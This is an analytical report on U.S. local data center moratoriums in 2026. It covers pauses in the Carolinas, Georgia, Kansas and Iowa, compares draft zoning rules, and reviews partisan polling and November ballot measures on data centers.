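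The Spartanburg County council began work on a one-year pause after another company applied for a permit to develop a data center at a bitcoin mining site. On June 15, the council told staff to draft an ordinance (Sanders and Sanders, 2026, *New York Pauses Large Data Centers*). It scheduled a special meeting for the following week to vote on the ordinance (Ground News, *Spartanburg County council schedules vote on data center pause*). Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* reports that the first vote was unanimous and that the pause covers pending applications that the county has not finalized.

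Sanders and Sanders wrote on July 20 that the moratorium was not yet in force, and its final adoption is unconfirmed. Blythewood Online nevertheless describes the project at the bitcoin site as blocked, even though the developer filed before the vote. Both accounts could be right if the county was applying the pending ordinance doctrine.

The pause did not stop a larger project by NorthMark Strategies, which was already converting a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory into a $2.8 billion computing center powered by its own gas generators. State regulators had first approved about 50 megawatts of generation. In March the company asked to raise that to about 450 by adding 11 gas turbines, six of them 54 megawatts each. Days after the council's first vote, hundreds of residents attended a three-hour meeting with the regulators, where they mostly discussed air pollution and generator noise.

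The county's pause could not undo approvals that NorthMark already had. But a vested right to build under local zoning doesn't replace state permits, and the company still needed the state's permission for about nine-tenths of the power it wanted, so the residents were right to complain to state officials. The Southern Environmental Law Center also asked the state's Public Service Commission to review the project and halt construction until it had ruled. The commission scheduled a hearing on that request for July 13, but the outcome is unconfirmed.

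### Charlotte and Rowan County

In neighboring North Carolina, Charlotte's council approved a 150-day pause on June 8 after residents campaigned against two data centers planned for the east of the city, but the pause exempted both. *Data center moratorium fever grows across North Carolina* (Thomae, 2026) reports that North Carolina law prohibits local moratoriums on active developments. Dana Alhasan, who helped organize a door-knocking campaign near one of the sites, said many residents had not known about the project.

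Rowan County's commissioners passed a one-year pause after complaints about a 400-acre project by Edged Energy, but they exempted that project. The company had bought the land in November and begun work.

Charlotte may also have trouble applying permanent rules to land that already allows data centers. A 2024 state law prevents local governments from reducing what owners may build without their written consent, according to Fahey (2026), in *Data center pause highlights growth debate*. On October 26 the council extended its pause until October 18, 2027, at the latest, but approved projects continue, according to the City of Charlotte.

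The table gives the status of each pause.

| Place | Length | June 2026 | December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York County, South Carolina | 9 months | Passed first and second readings | Adopted July 13; in force by its terms, to April 2027 | Hyslip |
| Chester County, South Carolina | 6 months | Passed first reading | Adopted July 20; in force by its terms, to January 2027 | WSOC-TV |
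| Spartanburg County, South Carolina | 1 year | Draft ordered June 15; first vote followed | Final adoption unconfirmed | Sanders and Sanders; Blythewood Online |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | Adopted June 8 | Extended to no later than October 18, 2027 | City of Charlotte |
| Rowan County, North Carolina | 1 year | Adopted | Expiry date unconfirmed | Thomae |

### Whether these pauses come too late

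Residents who complain that a pause came too late are mostly right about the buildings that prompted them to ask for it. The two projects in east Charlotte went ahead, as did Edged Energy's site and the Kohler plant. In York, Roddey warned his colleagues that when people hear of a moratorium, "they think it's going to shut down the existing approval we already have." He was right to want an answer on this before voting, and the council could have spared neighbors some confusion by getting one.

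Officials reply that they can't legally do more. Charlotte councilwoman Victoria Watlington said she understood why people asked the city to act before pending projects did any harm. But she opposed freezing projects that already had permits, because the city could face serious legal consequences at taxpayers' expense, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026). She is probably right. A council that stopped a vested project would break state law, and the owner could also claim compensation for a taking, so the city would probably pay for the delay without preventing the data center.

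That reply doesn't explain why the officials acted so late. York's council approved its deal with QTS under a code name nearly three years before it voted on a moratorium. County Manager Josh Edwards said such names are standard practice across the state when counties recruit businesses. Even if they are, residents can't ask for a pause on a project they have never heard of. The county should have protected the campus's neighbors before approving the plans, when it could still set conditions on noise and generators.

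A pause can still do some good if a campus is only partly built. Nine equally noisy buildings would be only about 3.5 decibels louder than four at the same distance, which neighbors would notice but might not find much worse. But generator tests and power use would more than double.

York also has some bargaining power left, because QTS will need the county's approval for any later building that isn't vested. The county can't make QTS give up the rights it already has, but the company might agree to quieter fans or shorter generator tests at its first four buildings if that helped it get the other five approved.

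## What short pauses achieved in Georgia, Kansas and Iowa

A pause should be most useful before any developer has applied, because the new rules can then cover every project. Milton, Georgia, and Lawrence, Kansas, both paused that early. As of December 2026, neither city is known to have adopted new rules, nor are any of the three northwest Iowa counties that paused in June. Their pauses still have weeks or months to run, so it is too soon to call them failures. Older pauses in Georgia offer more evidence. DeKalb County spent a year writing detailed rules and then rejected them, and Bulloch County has extended a 90-day pause to about 16 months. There is little good evidence that pauses push projects elsewhere.

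### Milton's 30 days

The council of Milton, a small city north of Atlanta, voted unanimously on June 15 for a 30-day moratorium, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). City Attorney Ken Jarrard said the pause would "make sure that we're prepared, should we receive an application," so no application seems to have been pending. The moratorium covers rezonings, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, so it could keep even a finished data center from opening.

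Thirty days is too short to write zoning rules, so the June vote was probably a stopgap. On July 20, after a hearing at which two residents spoke, Milton's council unanimously extended the pause for up to 180 days. Staff are to use the time to review the city's zoning and its Unified Development Code, which contains its rules for building. The city announced the extension near the end of *Council honors Nan Buckner for lasting impact on equestrian community* (2026), which suggests it caused little controversy. Thirty days from June 15 was July 15, so the city may have had no pause for a few days before the extension, but nobody is known to have applied.

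The extended pause should last through January 2027 unless the council ends it sooner. No new ordinance or further extension is confirmed.

### Lawrence's two years

Lawrence had a more urgent reason to act, because its code let owners of industrial land build data centers by right. On June 9, a speaker named Krebs told the City Commission that Senate Bill 98, a state tax exemption for data centers, had increased developers' interest across Kansas, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence community members urge city commission to adopt moratorium on data centers* (2026). The commissioners did not adopt a pause that night but asked staff to bring them a proposal within 30 days, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission interested in a moratorium on data center development* (2026).

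On July 14 the Lawrence City Commission voted unanimously for a 24-month moratorium and began two changes to the code. One would require a special use permit for data centers, which would let the commission refuse them. Staff will study water, energy, residents' utility costs, noise, light and setbacks for the other. "The teeth are in the text amendment," Vice Mayor Mike Courtney said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission starts process of developing data center rules* (2026). If the pause ended without an amendment, developers could again build by right.

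Staff had proposed 12 months with the option of an extension. Planning director Jeff Crick said the work might take 12 months or 24, and the commissioners chose 24. That was more candid than adopting a short pause they expected to extend. The longer pause gives developers a date they can plan around, but it also gives staff less reason to hurry. Crick knew of no proposal for a data center in Lawrence, so the extra year may harm no one.

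The commissioners tried to avoid a lawsuit. Deputy City Attorney Randy Larkin told them that a five-year or indefinite moratorium would probably fail in court. The adopted version has a clause that lets a property owner ask for an exception, though some residents wanted the clause removed. Mayor Brad Finkeldei, a lawyer, said the clause means a developer must have a real project and apply for an exception before it has standing to sue. Without the clause, he said, a developer "could sue us tomorrow." The commission will judge requests by whether they fit the intent of the new rules. Nobody has written those rules yet, so the commission has a lot of freedom to refuse, and a developer could object to that too.

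Staff also have to define "data center." *Lawrence City Commission approves 2-year data center moratorium* (Lane and Kramer, 2026) says the pause applies to large-scale data centers, but the city probably already has many small ones. Crick said codes usually classify land by its main use, which would separate a hospital's server room from a building full of servers for hire. That is a sensible start, but it does not distinguish a small commercial data center from an AI campus.

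Other Kansas cities acted less quickly. In Gardner, southwest of Kansas City, a push for a moratorium had fizzled by June 2, according to the Johnson County Post's *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles* (2026). Neighboring Edgerton planned to consider a pause on June 11, but Mayor Don Roberts said an application from the Dubai company DAMAC Digital to convert a 400,000-square-foot warehouse would still stand. The outcome of Edgerton's vote is unconfirmed.

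### Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux counties

Three northwest Iowa counties, Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux, imposed pauses in June. Only Woodbury had a known project nearby. MidAmerican Energy, the local utility, confirmed in June that land in Salix was under consideration for a data center. Iowa Public Radio's *Potential data center sparks moratorium push in northwest Iowa* (2026) reports that a MidAmerican affiliate had acquired options on the land and planned to transfer them to a future electricity customer. Woodbury's pause could not stop the project because Salix had already annexed the site.

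The pause could still lead to rules for the rest of the county. The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors found that the zoning ordinance's land-use table did not list modern data centers. It told staff to propose definitions and standards, consult the county attorney and bring drafts to the planners and the board. In a separate 5–0 vote, the board asked the zoning commission to recommend changes to the permit process for industrial data centers and allowed the commission to hold public sessions.

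On July 31, Woodbury County (2026) announced three listening sessions. The Woodbury County Zoning Commission (2026) scheduled one in Moville for September 21 and another in Salix for November 9, which is more than four months into the 12-month pause. The county was doing the work it had promised, but slowly. No draft ordinance has been confirmed, and the commission has until late June 2027 to write one and get it through the board of supervisors, unless the board extends the pause.

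Plymouth County's pause covers only large-scale data centers and industrial battery storage. KLEM reported that board chair Don Kass was most worried about water use and about data centers soon becoming brownfields, abandoned industrial sites that are hard to reuse. A rule requiring developers to set aside money for demolition could address the second worry. Sioux County's pause applies to data center and battery projects of any size, according to Hayworth. The vote counts and any replacement rules are unconfirmed in both counties.

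Other counties in the area have since made similar decisions. Emmet County adopted a one-year pause on August 25, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Growing Trend* (2026). O'Brien County adopted a pause in May that ends on December 31, according to *O' Brien County Supervisors Press Pause in New Construction* (2026). Its supervisors will soon have to extend it or let developers apply.

### DeKalb County's rejected rules

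DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, has had a moratorium since July 2025. In December 2025 commissioners unanimously extended it to June 23, 2026 (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2025). On June 9 they voted 5–2 (Fox 5 Atlanta) to add 100 days, to September 30 (WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium*, 2026).

By then staff had produced a fourth draft of rules for data centers. On June 23 the commissioners postponed a decision until August 11, but later that day they reopened the matter and unanimously rejected the draft. Williams (2026) reports in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* that at least a dozen residents had spoken against it and nobody had spoken for it. Commissioner Mereda Davis Johnson, who helped reopen the matter, said only that she and the public wanted the draft denied.

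Some residents complained that they had less than a week to read the latest version, a fair reason to delay the vote. Others opposed any rules allowing data centers. "We do not want data centers in DeKalb County, period," said Gina Mangham. But rejecting the draft did not ban data centers. "They do not exist in our code," Commissioner LaDena Bolton had warned that morning. Once the moratorium ends, a developer could argue that a data center resembles a use the code already allows, as a town attorney feared in East Fishkill, New York.

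A basic weakness of using a pause to write rules is that the residents who persuade a board to pause often want no data centers at all. They have little reason to support the rules that would end the pause, so the board has to choose between disappointing them and extending it. In Lawrence, one resident asked commissioners for a "total ban on hyperscale data centers," so the commissioners may face the same choice when their planners finish.

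### Comparing the rules

DeKalb's draft can still be compared with rules from other places. Linn County, in eastern Iowa, wrote an ordinance early in 2026 as it faced its third data center. Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, is the clearest case here of a pause that led to new rules. It extended a pause in March, adopted rules on April 7 and immediately asked its planners for stricter ones, according to Grady Newsource's *Concerned resident speaks at Athens-Clarke County Planning Commission*. The table also includes Nashville's ordinance, which the council passed on the same night as its pause.

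| Rule | DeKalb County draft, rejected June 23 | Linn County ordinance | Athens-Clarke additions, requested April 7 | Nashville ordinance, adopted July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 500 feet from residential land, 750 feet from parks and trails | 1,000 feet from residential land | 500 feet from any property line | Half a mile from homes, schools and parks |
| Noise | Noise study; no decibel limit listed | Limits; figures unconfirmed | None listed | Limits; figures unconfirmed |
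| Water | Consumption plan; closed-loop cooling or an approved alternative | Study, then a water-use agreement before construction | Consumption plan | Closed-loop cooling; public reports |
| Power | Consumption plan and study of transmission lines | Unconfirmed | Consumption plan; disclosure of who has priority in a shortage | Public reports |
| Generators | None listed | Unconfirmed | None listed | Restrictions on those that produce emissions |
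| Special permit | Required in industrial districts from 20,000 square feet | Unconfirmed; development agreement required | Unconfirmed | Special exception and public hearing |
| Size limit | 1 million square feet for a campus | Unconfirmed | To be drafted | 500,000 square feet |
| Source | DeKalb County | Inside Climate News; Corridor Business Journal | Grady Newsource | BTW Media; News Channel 5 |

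The DeKalb column follows DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*. Williams reported that the draft would have raised the distance from homes to 750 feet, but the county applies that figure to parks and trails and keeps 500 feet for residential land. The Linn County details come from Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning* and the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors* (2026). Developers there must also pay for road damage and contribute to a community fund.

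A serious developer can meet most of these requirements. Studies of water, power and noise cost little compared with a data center, and with them the commissioners of Hood County, Texas, would have had the figures they lacked. Developers already promise closed-loop cooling. Linn County's water-use agreement is stricter than a study because the county can enforce it.

DeKalb's draft was unusually careful about measuring noise, requiring readings on the C-weighted scale as well as the usual A-weighted one. The C scale gives much more weight to low-pitched sound, so an inspector using both could catch a hum that the A scale alone would miss. But without a decibel limit, the inspector would have nothing to compare the readings with.

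Special permits make planning harder for developers, because a company can spend months on an application, meet every written standard and still lose the vote. Residents see this as the main advantage, since they get a hearing and elected officials can refuse a project. The permit requirement becomes a ban only if a board refuses every applicant.

Whether a minimum distance from homes amounts to a ban depends on the size of the site. Suppose a site is square and surrounded by homes, and the county measures from the edge of the site to the building. On the 23.5-acre site beside the Nashville Zoo, a 500-foot rule would leave a space about 12 feet wide. On a 155-acre site, it would leave about 59 acres. Linn County's 1,000-foot rule would leave about 8 acres of the larger site, which is enough for a substantial building. Nashville's half-mile rule would leave none of it.

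Distance rules favor big rural campuses over small urban data centers. They protect close neighbors but do little about electricity prices or a campus's total water use. Athens-Clarke's proposed setback of 500 feet from any property line would be especially hard on small sites because it would apply even where the neighbor is a factory. A square site would need more than 23 acres to fit any building.

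A size limit can also rule out a particular project. A developer has proposed a data center of more than 1 million square feet on 155 acres in south DeKalb, according to 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026). The site is large enough to meet DeKalb's 500-foot distance requirement, but the building would have exceeded the draft's size limit. The developer could probably have met that limit by making the building smaller. The draft would also have banned data centers within half a mile of a major transit stop, and a developer could not comply with that rule by redesigning the building.

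None of these four sets of rules clearly bans data centers from a whole county. Nashville's comes closest. Planners could map the industrial land more than half a mile from every home, school and park, and if there were almost none, the ordinance would be a ban in practice.

### Bulloch County and the ban it did not pass

Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, began a 90-day moratorium on February 17, 2026. The commissioners wanted to decide whether to prohibit or allow data centers, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026). On May 5 they extended it to December 31 and told staff to draft a ban. Frank Davis, who spoke at the hearing, supported more time for study but did not ask for a ban, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers*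 (2026).

Commissioners postponed the ban 3–2 on August 4 and rejected it 4–3 on September 1. Direct Message News' *Bulloch County, Georgia did not reject a data center ban* (2026) is the source for these votes, which are less certain than the rest. On December 1 they extended the moratorium for another six months by a 3–0 vote, with only the minimum number of members present, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). If the new period starts when the old one ends, the pause will run until about the end of June 2027, more than five times as long as the commissioners first planned.

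Nobody has been able to get a permit for a data center on unincorporated land in Bulloch County since February, which supports critics who call pauses disguised bans. But if the September vote was reported correctly, a majority declined to ban data centers when they had the chance. The commissioners seem undecided, and extending the pause is easier than choosing. While the pause lasts, it has the same effect on a developer as a ban, except that the company might keep paying for an option on land in the hope that the county will later allow data centers.

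DeKalb has at least drafted rules and voted on them, so its first year looks much more like real planning. An extension beyond September would be harder to defend, because the commissioners rejected the draft without saying what a better one should contain. Commissioner Ted Terry wanted more study of the heat that large data centers give off, citing an Arizona State University study that found measurable warming in nearby neighborhoods. That may be worth studying, but if every new subject for study justified an extension, the moratorium could continue indefinitely.

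A company has sued DeKalb County for $30 million. It claims that county leaders let it believe for years that it could build a data center on its land, then imposed the moratorium, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). The lawsuit's outcome is unconfirmed, as is whether the moratorium continued after September 30.

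Extensions are common in Georgia. WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026) reported one in August. At the end of that month, Dougherty County's commissioners voted 6–1 to extend theirs to February 27, 2027, unless they adopt new zoning first, according to the county's *County Extends Review Period for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). In November, Marietta extended its pause to the end of 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). These examples probably exaggerate the pattern, because reporters are more likely to cover an extension than an expiration.

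A ban is not always permanent. In November, one Georgia city was considering whether to replace its ban with restrictions that its mayor said would help keep data centers away from schools, churches and homes, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026). Other communities were adding limits at the time.

On July 1, Linn County's supervisors voted 2–1 for a moratorium, even though they had finished writing their data center ordinance months earlier. Supervisor Brandy Meisheid said the county was still "open for business" but "not open for business at any cost," according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026). She also said that restarting the nearby Duane Arnold nuclear plant depended on money from data center developers, so a long pause could also affect the power supply.

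The table gives the status of each pause.

| Place | June 2026 | December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milton, Georgia | 30-day pause adopted June 15 | Extended July 20; in force by its terms, through January 2027 | City of Milton |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | Extended June 9 to September 30; draft rules rejected June 23 | Unconfirmed since September 30 | WABE; Williams |
| Bulloch County, Georgia | In force | Extended December 1 for six months | Statesboro Herald |
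| Lawrence, Kansas | Commission requested a proposal June 9 | Adopted July 14; in force by its terms, to July 2028 | Lawrence Journal-World |
| Gardner, Kansas | Push for a pause had failed by June 2 | No pause confirmed | Johnson County Post |
| Woodbury County, Iowa | 12-month pause adopted June 23 | In force by its terms, to June 2027; no new rules confirmed | Woodbury County Board of Supervisors |
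| Plymouth County, Iowa | 1-year pause adopted June 16 | In force by its terms, to June 16, 2027; no new rules confirmed | KLEM |
| Sioux County, Iowa | 1-year pause adopted June 16 | In force by its terms, to June 2027; no new rules confirmed | Hayworth |
| Linn County, Iowa | Pause not yet adopted | Adopted July 1; proposed end date January 1, 2028 | Corridor Business Journal |

### Whether projects move next door

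To show that a pause displaced a project, a researcher would need evidence that the same company or customer soon began building something similar elsewhere, and that it would otherwise have built at the first site. The project that moved from Memphis into Mississippi meets part of this test. But the AI Now Institute, which cites the case in arguing for a national moratorium, attributes the move to local resistance, which can drive a company away without any pause.

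A developer may also avoid a county's rules by finding land inside a city or asking a city to annex its site, because a county pause usually stops at the city limits. The Salix project shows how well annexation can work, though Woodbury's pause did not cause it. The town annexed the land in April, two months before the pause. In Bulloch County, developers could try Statesboro, which drafted its own data center rules in May. The City of Statesboro's *Ordinance 2026-01* (2026) is meant partly to protect existing customers' power and water, but its adoption is unconfirmed.

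Lawrence's moratorium has a similar gap. Commissioners cannot impose it on the University of Kansas or Haskell Indian Nations University, so they wanted to invite both to join. Finkeldei also wanted the city's rules to be stricter than those of surrounding Douglas County. If the county reasoned the same way, each could keep tightening its rules to avoid being the easier place to build.

Pauses do seem to spread when people fear projects in other places. In August, *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that after OpenAI announced a data center near the Georgia coast, several local governments there adopted or considered moratoriums, and Savannah's council scheduled a vote. This is evidence of a reaction to a large project nearby, but it would be evidence of displacement only if developers had turned to Savannah because somewhere else had refused them.

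Displacement may also be hard to see because companies often pursue several sites when they want only one. If a county pauses, the company can choose another. Officials in the two places may never learn that they were competing, especially if the company used a code name in both.

### Counts of canceled and delayed projects

Counts of canceled and delayed projects are not conclusive evidence of how pauses affect construction, because none of them tracks where a project goes next. The SemiAnalysis audit reviewed projects one by one, which is the best method for judging this effect, and found about one probable delay for every hundred moratoriums. The firm sells research to investors and technology companies, which have good reason to want an accurate forecast.

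The much larger figure of 48 projects worth $156 billion, or about $3.3 billion each, covers every kind of local opposition in 2025 and counts delayed projects at their full value. Law firms that advise developers on local opposition and companies that track local meetings for clients have a commercial interest in quoting such a large number. Campaigners also like it because it makes them look powerful.

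The pauses in Milton, Lawrence, Plymouth and Sioux would all be included in a count of moratoriums, but none is known to have delayed a project. Woodbury's isn't known to have delayed one either, since it doesn't cover the Salix site. DeKalb's may have delayed at least one, if the company that sued can prove that the moratorium stopped a data center it was ready to build.

These counts would leave out a developer that considered Lawrence and chose another city without announcing it. Comparing companies' private lists of possible sites before and after a pause would be the best way to find such cases, but developers have little reason to publish those lists.

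## How far the opposition crosses party lines

Opposition to nearby data centers is broadly bipartisan among residents, but less clearly so among politicians. Most Democrats and, in most polls, most Republicans say they would oppose a data center near their homes. Boards in both heavily Republican and heavily Democratic counties have voted for pauses, but New York's legislature divided largely along party lines over a statewide pause, and governors of both parties have resisted such pauses. In November 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, a state Donald Trump carried in 2024.

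### What the polls measure

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% opposed building a data center in their area to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while about a quarter were in favor. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed, but strong opposition was most common among Democrats, at 56%, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans.

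Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports much less opposition than Gallup found at almost the same time, with 49% opposed in February and March. The difference is probably mainly because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while the choices Gallup reported ran only from strongly favor to strongly oppose. Gallup's number may be the better guide to a referendum, in which voters also have to pick a side, but Annenberg's better reflects how many people already have an opinion.

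Opposition has grown since then. When Annenberg asked 1,320 adult citizens again between June 16 and July 19, 61% were opposed. Opposition was 69% among Democrats, 54% among Republicans and 53% among independents. The margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true Republican figure could be slightly below half.

Polls for Politico about a data center within three miles of home show a wider partisan gap. In July, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, concluded that attitudes had become more hostile and more polarized in six months. By October, half of all respondents were opposed, up from 28% in January, according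 to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

People also support halting data centers far from their own homes. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports a May survey of 4,118 registered voters in which majorities of both parties backed a nationwide pause. OPB (2026) reports that 66% of Oregon voters, but only a bare majority of Republicans, supported temporarily blocking AI data centers.

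| Poll | When | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Strongly oppose one in their area | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Heatmap | May | Support a national moratorium | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Oppose new ones in their area | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Politico, in the Washington Examiner | July | Oppose one within three miles | 53% of Harris voters | Not given | 33% of Trump voters |
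| Oregon voters, in OPB | By August | Support a temporary block | 77% | Not given | 51% |

The gap between the parties in these polls ranges from 11 to 26 points. The Politico poll is the only one in which most people on the Republican side were not opposed, and some of them may have had no view. A later Heatmap survey, from mid-August, found stronger Republican opposition. TechRadar (2026) reports that opponents of a nearby data center outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats. If every Republican had taken a side, a 43-point margin would mean about seven in ten were opposed.

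Rural opinion is further evidence that the opposition extends beyond Democrats. In a June poll of 1,200 registered voters in Texas, a majority opposed data centers in their community, as did nearly two-thirds of rural voters, according to Insurance Journal's *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction* (2026). Rural Texas votes overwhelmingly Republican, so many of these rural opponents must be Republicans. In Heatmap's May survey, rural voters were almost 10 percentage points more likely than others to support a moratorium.

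### How officials have acted

Counties that backed Trump in 2024 and counties that backed Harris both voted for pauses in June. Trump comfortably carried Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux counties in Iowa, which all adopted pauses. He also carried York County, South Carolina, whose council approved a pause 7–0 on second reading. Harris won DeKalb County, Georgia, where commissioners extended a pause on June 9, and Dane County, Wisconsin, whose board voted for one on June 4.

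Politicians in both Republican and Democratic areas have voted for a pause, but these votes don't necessarily show the parties working together. Many local boards are nonpartisan or have members from only one party, so a unanimous vote in a county like Woodbury may involve no compromise. Disagreements often occur in places where one party dominates. In heavily Republican Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice rejected a pause by a single vote, and the city of San Marcos passed its ban 4–3.

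Several Republicans with statewide ambitions have sided with residents who oppose data centers. Representative Nancy Mace has backed a pause in South Carolina. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, endorsed one in August, Politico reports. In Florida, Representative Byron Donalds spent more than $2 million on a single ad in his primary for governor, promising to "protect" the state from data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Texas Republican Party has taken a more modest position, making the regulation of large data centers a legislative priority.

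Other Republicans want data centers built. Levy (2026), of the Associated Press, calls Trump perhaps the industry's biggest booster. In Missouri, Governor Mike Kehoe proudly announced a $15 billion Google data center in New Florence, where residents were already suing to stop an Amazon data center across the road. Sabrina Cope, who organizes opponents in New Florence's very conservative county, told Heatmap that neighbors were "turning up their nose" at the White House's support for such projects. In Republican-leaning Cochise County, Arizona, the board of supervisors wrote an angry letter to the state's Democratic attorney general after she asked the board to postpone decisions on a SpaceX data center. The board's chair said the county was giving every applicant "a fair shake."

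Democrats disagree among themselves too. Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium, Gretchen Whitmer opposes blocking data centers in Michigan, and Kathy Hochul called the question "a local decision for municipalities" two months before she ordered New York's pause. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker proposed pausing tax breaks for data centers but not their construction, and organized labor asked him to drop the proposal, Capitol Fax (2026) reports. Unions are an important part of the Democratic coalition, and construction jobs matter to them.

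Candidates have tended to attack whoever holds office over data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives examples from both parties. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Republican Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers." In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa accused Republican Governor Greg Abbott of being too sympathetic to data centers. In Pennsylvania, the Republican challenger criticized Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro for favoring technology companies, and Shapiro then issued new restrictions. These races fit the description of the movement in Mehlman's *Six-Chart Sunday* (2026) as "more Outside vs Inside (populism) than Red vs Blue."

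Opposition could become more partisan if voters come to see data centers as a Republican project. Politico counted 579 ads mentioning data centers in battleground races for Congress and governor. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Nearly half of Americans now name Republicans as the party most eager to build, up from 38% in January. When asked about candidates who oppose a local data center, 47% of respondents said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who did so, and 36% said the same of a Republican. But supporting a data center hurts candidates of both parties about equally, with 41% saying they would be less likely to vote for a Republican who did and 39% for a Democrat.

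### Monterey Park and the November ballot

Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers on June 2 with 90% of the vote. The city leans Democratic, but a measure can hardly win that large a share without support from both parties. If Republicans had been 20% of the voters and all the votes against the ban had come from them, half of them would still have voted for it.

Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 local data center measures on November 3 in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a summary for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have favored them.

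| What voters decided | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | 3 in Ohio, 1 each in California and Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | 8 in Ohio, 3 in Kansas, 1 in Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning for unincorporated areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Approved a requirement for voter approval | 2 | Ohio and Wisconsin |
| Approved financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
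| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Defeated a non-binding statement of support | 7 | 5 in Illinois, 1 each in New Jersey and Ohio |
| Defeated a rezoning or a new permitted use | 5 | 4 in Ohio, 1 in Nevada |
| Defeated terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |

Voters in Adams County, a rural and heavily Republican part of southern Ohio, approved zoning for two unincorporated areas, even though landowners in such places often resist it. Data centers in those areas will now need land zoned for them.

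Six local votes in 2026 went in favor of limits. The one exception came later in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The requirement covered more than data centers, so some people may have voted against it for reasons unrelated to them. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, but their results are unconfirmed.

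Local measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, so they are not a random sample of American towns. Vote counts also do not record voters' parties. But the results are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because the voters had heard both sides and knew that most of the results would have consequences.

The national midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are harder to interpret. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and this is probably right. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, claims that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the elections. An NBC exit poll seems to support that claim, since 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial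 or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But voters can call an issue a major factor and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway, and the poll asked about AI and data centers together.

The issue could have large consequences even if it changed few votes. Hashim expects Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction further, and cites Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the capacity planned nationwide. This forecast concerns what newly elected officials might do, so it does not contradict the SemiAnalysis finding that local pauses have delayed very little. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more oversight and enforcement from Congress in the coming year.

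### Why different groups object

In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic or losing land they wanted for something else, and a similar share mentioned utility bills and other costs. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. Supporters agreed more on their reasons, with 55% citing jobs.

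The parties differ most over the environment. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for it, counting independents who lean toward each party. The gap was 11 points on home energy costs and 5 on local tax revenue. The two parties can therefore unite more easily over electricity bills than over climate change. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that by August, 49% of all Americans thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, up from 30% in January.

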